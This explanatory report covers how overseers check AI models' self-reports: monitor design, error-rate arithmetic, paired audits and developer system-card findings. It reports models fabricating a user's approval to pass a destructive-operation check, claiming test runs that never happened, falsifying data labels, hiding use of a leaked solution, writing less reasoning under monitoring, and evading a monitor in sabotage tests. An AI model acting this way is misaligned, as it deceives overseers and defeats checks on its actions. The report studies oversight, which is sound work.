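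### Relying on a monitor

A monitor should judge the work in a fresh conversation. This is the easiest requirement to meet, and the wording of the prompt matters little. Khullar and colleagues tried several prompts, including one that asked for a fair judgment, and the ratings barely changed. A different model is usually a better monitor than the one that did the work, provided it is accurate and doesn't make the same mistakes.

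The overseer also has to decide what the monitor reads. OpenAI compares monitors that read only the model's reasoning text, only its actions, or both, and measures each by the share of bad cases it catches. Actions alone often reveal severe damage, but they are less useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, which can look like an honest failure. Reasoning text can help with that, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. In one test, the model wrote much less when it was told about a monitor that read its reasoning.

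A model's reasoning text is also a report by the model, so a monitor that relies on it is partly exposed to the bias it is meant to catch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results underscore the need for audits that go beyond reading the reasoning. Confessions may help, since OpenAI found that they still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

The same problem arises when a safety check relies on the model's own report of a fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a case from the company's internal use. A check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Such attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A check that looked for the approval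 in the user's own messages would have rejected the quotation.

A monitor's own error rates need to be measured, but it can be worth using even if most of its alarms are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are false, and the monitor flags 90 of these along with 5% of the accurate ones. It raises 585 alarms, of which about 15% are correct. At the earlier costs of 1 per review and 20 per missed error, reviewing the alarms costs 585 and the ten missed errors cost 200, for a total of 785. Accepting every report would cost 2,000, and reviewing every report would cost 10,000.

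Its misses are harder to measure than its false alarms, because nobody reviews the reports it passes. If an overseer checks 400 of those reports at random and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. That rate would mean about 70 missed errors among the 9,415 reports that passed, when the real number in this example is 10.

Developers can also measure how often a monitor misses misbehavior by instructing a model to misbehave. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 do ordinary work on a Linux machine and secretly complete a harmful side task while another Claude model monitored it. In the setting where the model was hardest to catch, it completed the side task undetected in about 22% of attempts. It completed the task in only about half of its attempts, so the monitor missed more than two-fifths of the completed tasks. An overseer needs the second figure, but it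 comes from a model given a prompt optimized to evade the monitor, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

When people grade a sample to measure the monitor's errors, the mix of right and wrong answers in the sample affects the precision of the corrected pass rate. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 grades a system that is right 30% of the time. With 200 human labels split evenly between right and wrong answers, the corrected pass rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, even if the judge grades unlimited answers. With 168 wrong answers and 32 right ones, the margin falls to about 10 points. Lee and colleagues propose estimating the best split from a pilot sample of about ten answers of each kind.

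### Tasks whose outcomes nobody can check

All of these designs need known outcomes at some stage. For some tasks, such as long-range forecasts and advice on strategy, nobody will know the outcome in time, if ever. Reviewers can't check the outcome either, so they are less useful for these tasks. If a reviewer catches only one error in ten, the cutoff in the earlier formula falls to 0.50, so review isn't worthwhile for any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

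Even when a report's conclusion is hard to check, overseers can usually check its claims about what the model did. In a chat where it had no way to run code, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game, then reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively." Finding out which strategy is better might take a lot of work, but the record shows that no runs took place. Checks like this are reliable for claims about what the model did, but they can't detect poor judgment in work that the model described accurately.

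Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into text, and the output indicated that the model had never run the test. Such a tool could provide more evidence when there are no outcomes to check. But Anthropic mostly applied it to conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, so the example doesn't show how many unflagged fabrications the tool would find.

Paired-input audits do not require outcome data. Anthropic had Claude grade transcripts of bad behavior, telling it in one condition that Claude had produced them and in the other that another developer's model had. Claude Mythos 5.1 graded work labeled as Claude's about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently. This small difference is reassuring about the effect of the label, but not about the larger leniency toward work that a model has just produced. As with any paired test, both grades could also be wrong.

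Overseers can also measure a model's bias on tasks that have answers, such as forecasts that resolve within a month, and apply the correction to similar tasks that don't. But nobody can confirm that the bias is the same on both. In tests by Afrin and Shihab, corrections borrowed from another area sometimes made reports worse, and on a task without outcomes, overseers would not be able to tell if this had happened.

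Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

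A model's admission of a fault is stronger evidence that an answer is faulty than the lack of an admission is that the answer is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 answers have a serious fault. The model admits 12 of these faults and wrongly reports a fault in four of the 80 sound answers. An admission then raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 75%, but the lack of one lowers it only to about 9.5%, which is still above the 5% that the original cutoff allows.

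These figures also have to come from tasks where someone can check the faults, and they may be too optimistic for subtle faults the model can't recognize. Asking the model again isn't a dependable remedy. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, GPT-6 Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

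If all the available evidence leaves a 9.5% chance of a serious fault, the expected loss from accepting the answer is 1.9, using the earlier figures. When a review would catch few faults, the overseer is left to decide whether the answer is worth that expected loss or should be used only for decisions where a mistake would do less harm.

### What developers and regulators do in practice

Anthropic's system card, published on September 1, 2026, describes several outside checks on Claude Mythos 5.1's reports. During training, a classifier flagged cases where the final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, the rate was 0.18% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, the files for a coding task already contained the solution, and 70.1% of the time Claude Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user.

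The two figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure anything by itself. But a classifier that detects clear contradictions will miss most omissions, and a low rate of false statements doesn't mean users learn what they need to know.

Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which an investigator model probed the tested model's behavior and a judge model scored it for problems such as false claims of completion. Claude Mythos 5 was the judge and one of the investigators. Anthropic lists long tasks and work involving several agents among the possible blind spots. Using a closely related judge may be another, because similar models often make the same mistakes.

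OpenAI's card, published on September 3, 2026, reports a test of misleading statements about coding work, including false claims to have completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says requires significant compute.

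Both companies had outsiders test their models, though Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Even limited outside testing can find problems that internal tests miss. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught recent incidents that its own evaluations did not, including one in which its model read files outside its test environment.

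Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Under that framework, external evaluators test versions of its models, and Anthropic uses their findings in decisions about systemic risks and launch. This is the company's own account of its compliance, so it doesn't establish that either regime requires outside checks on what models report about themselves.
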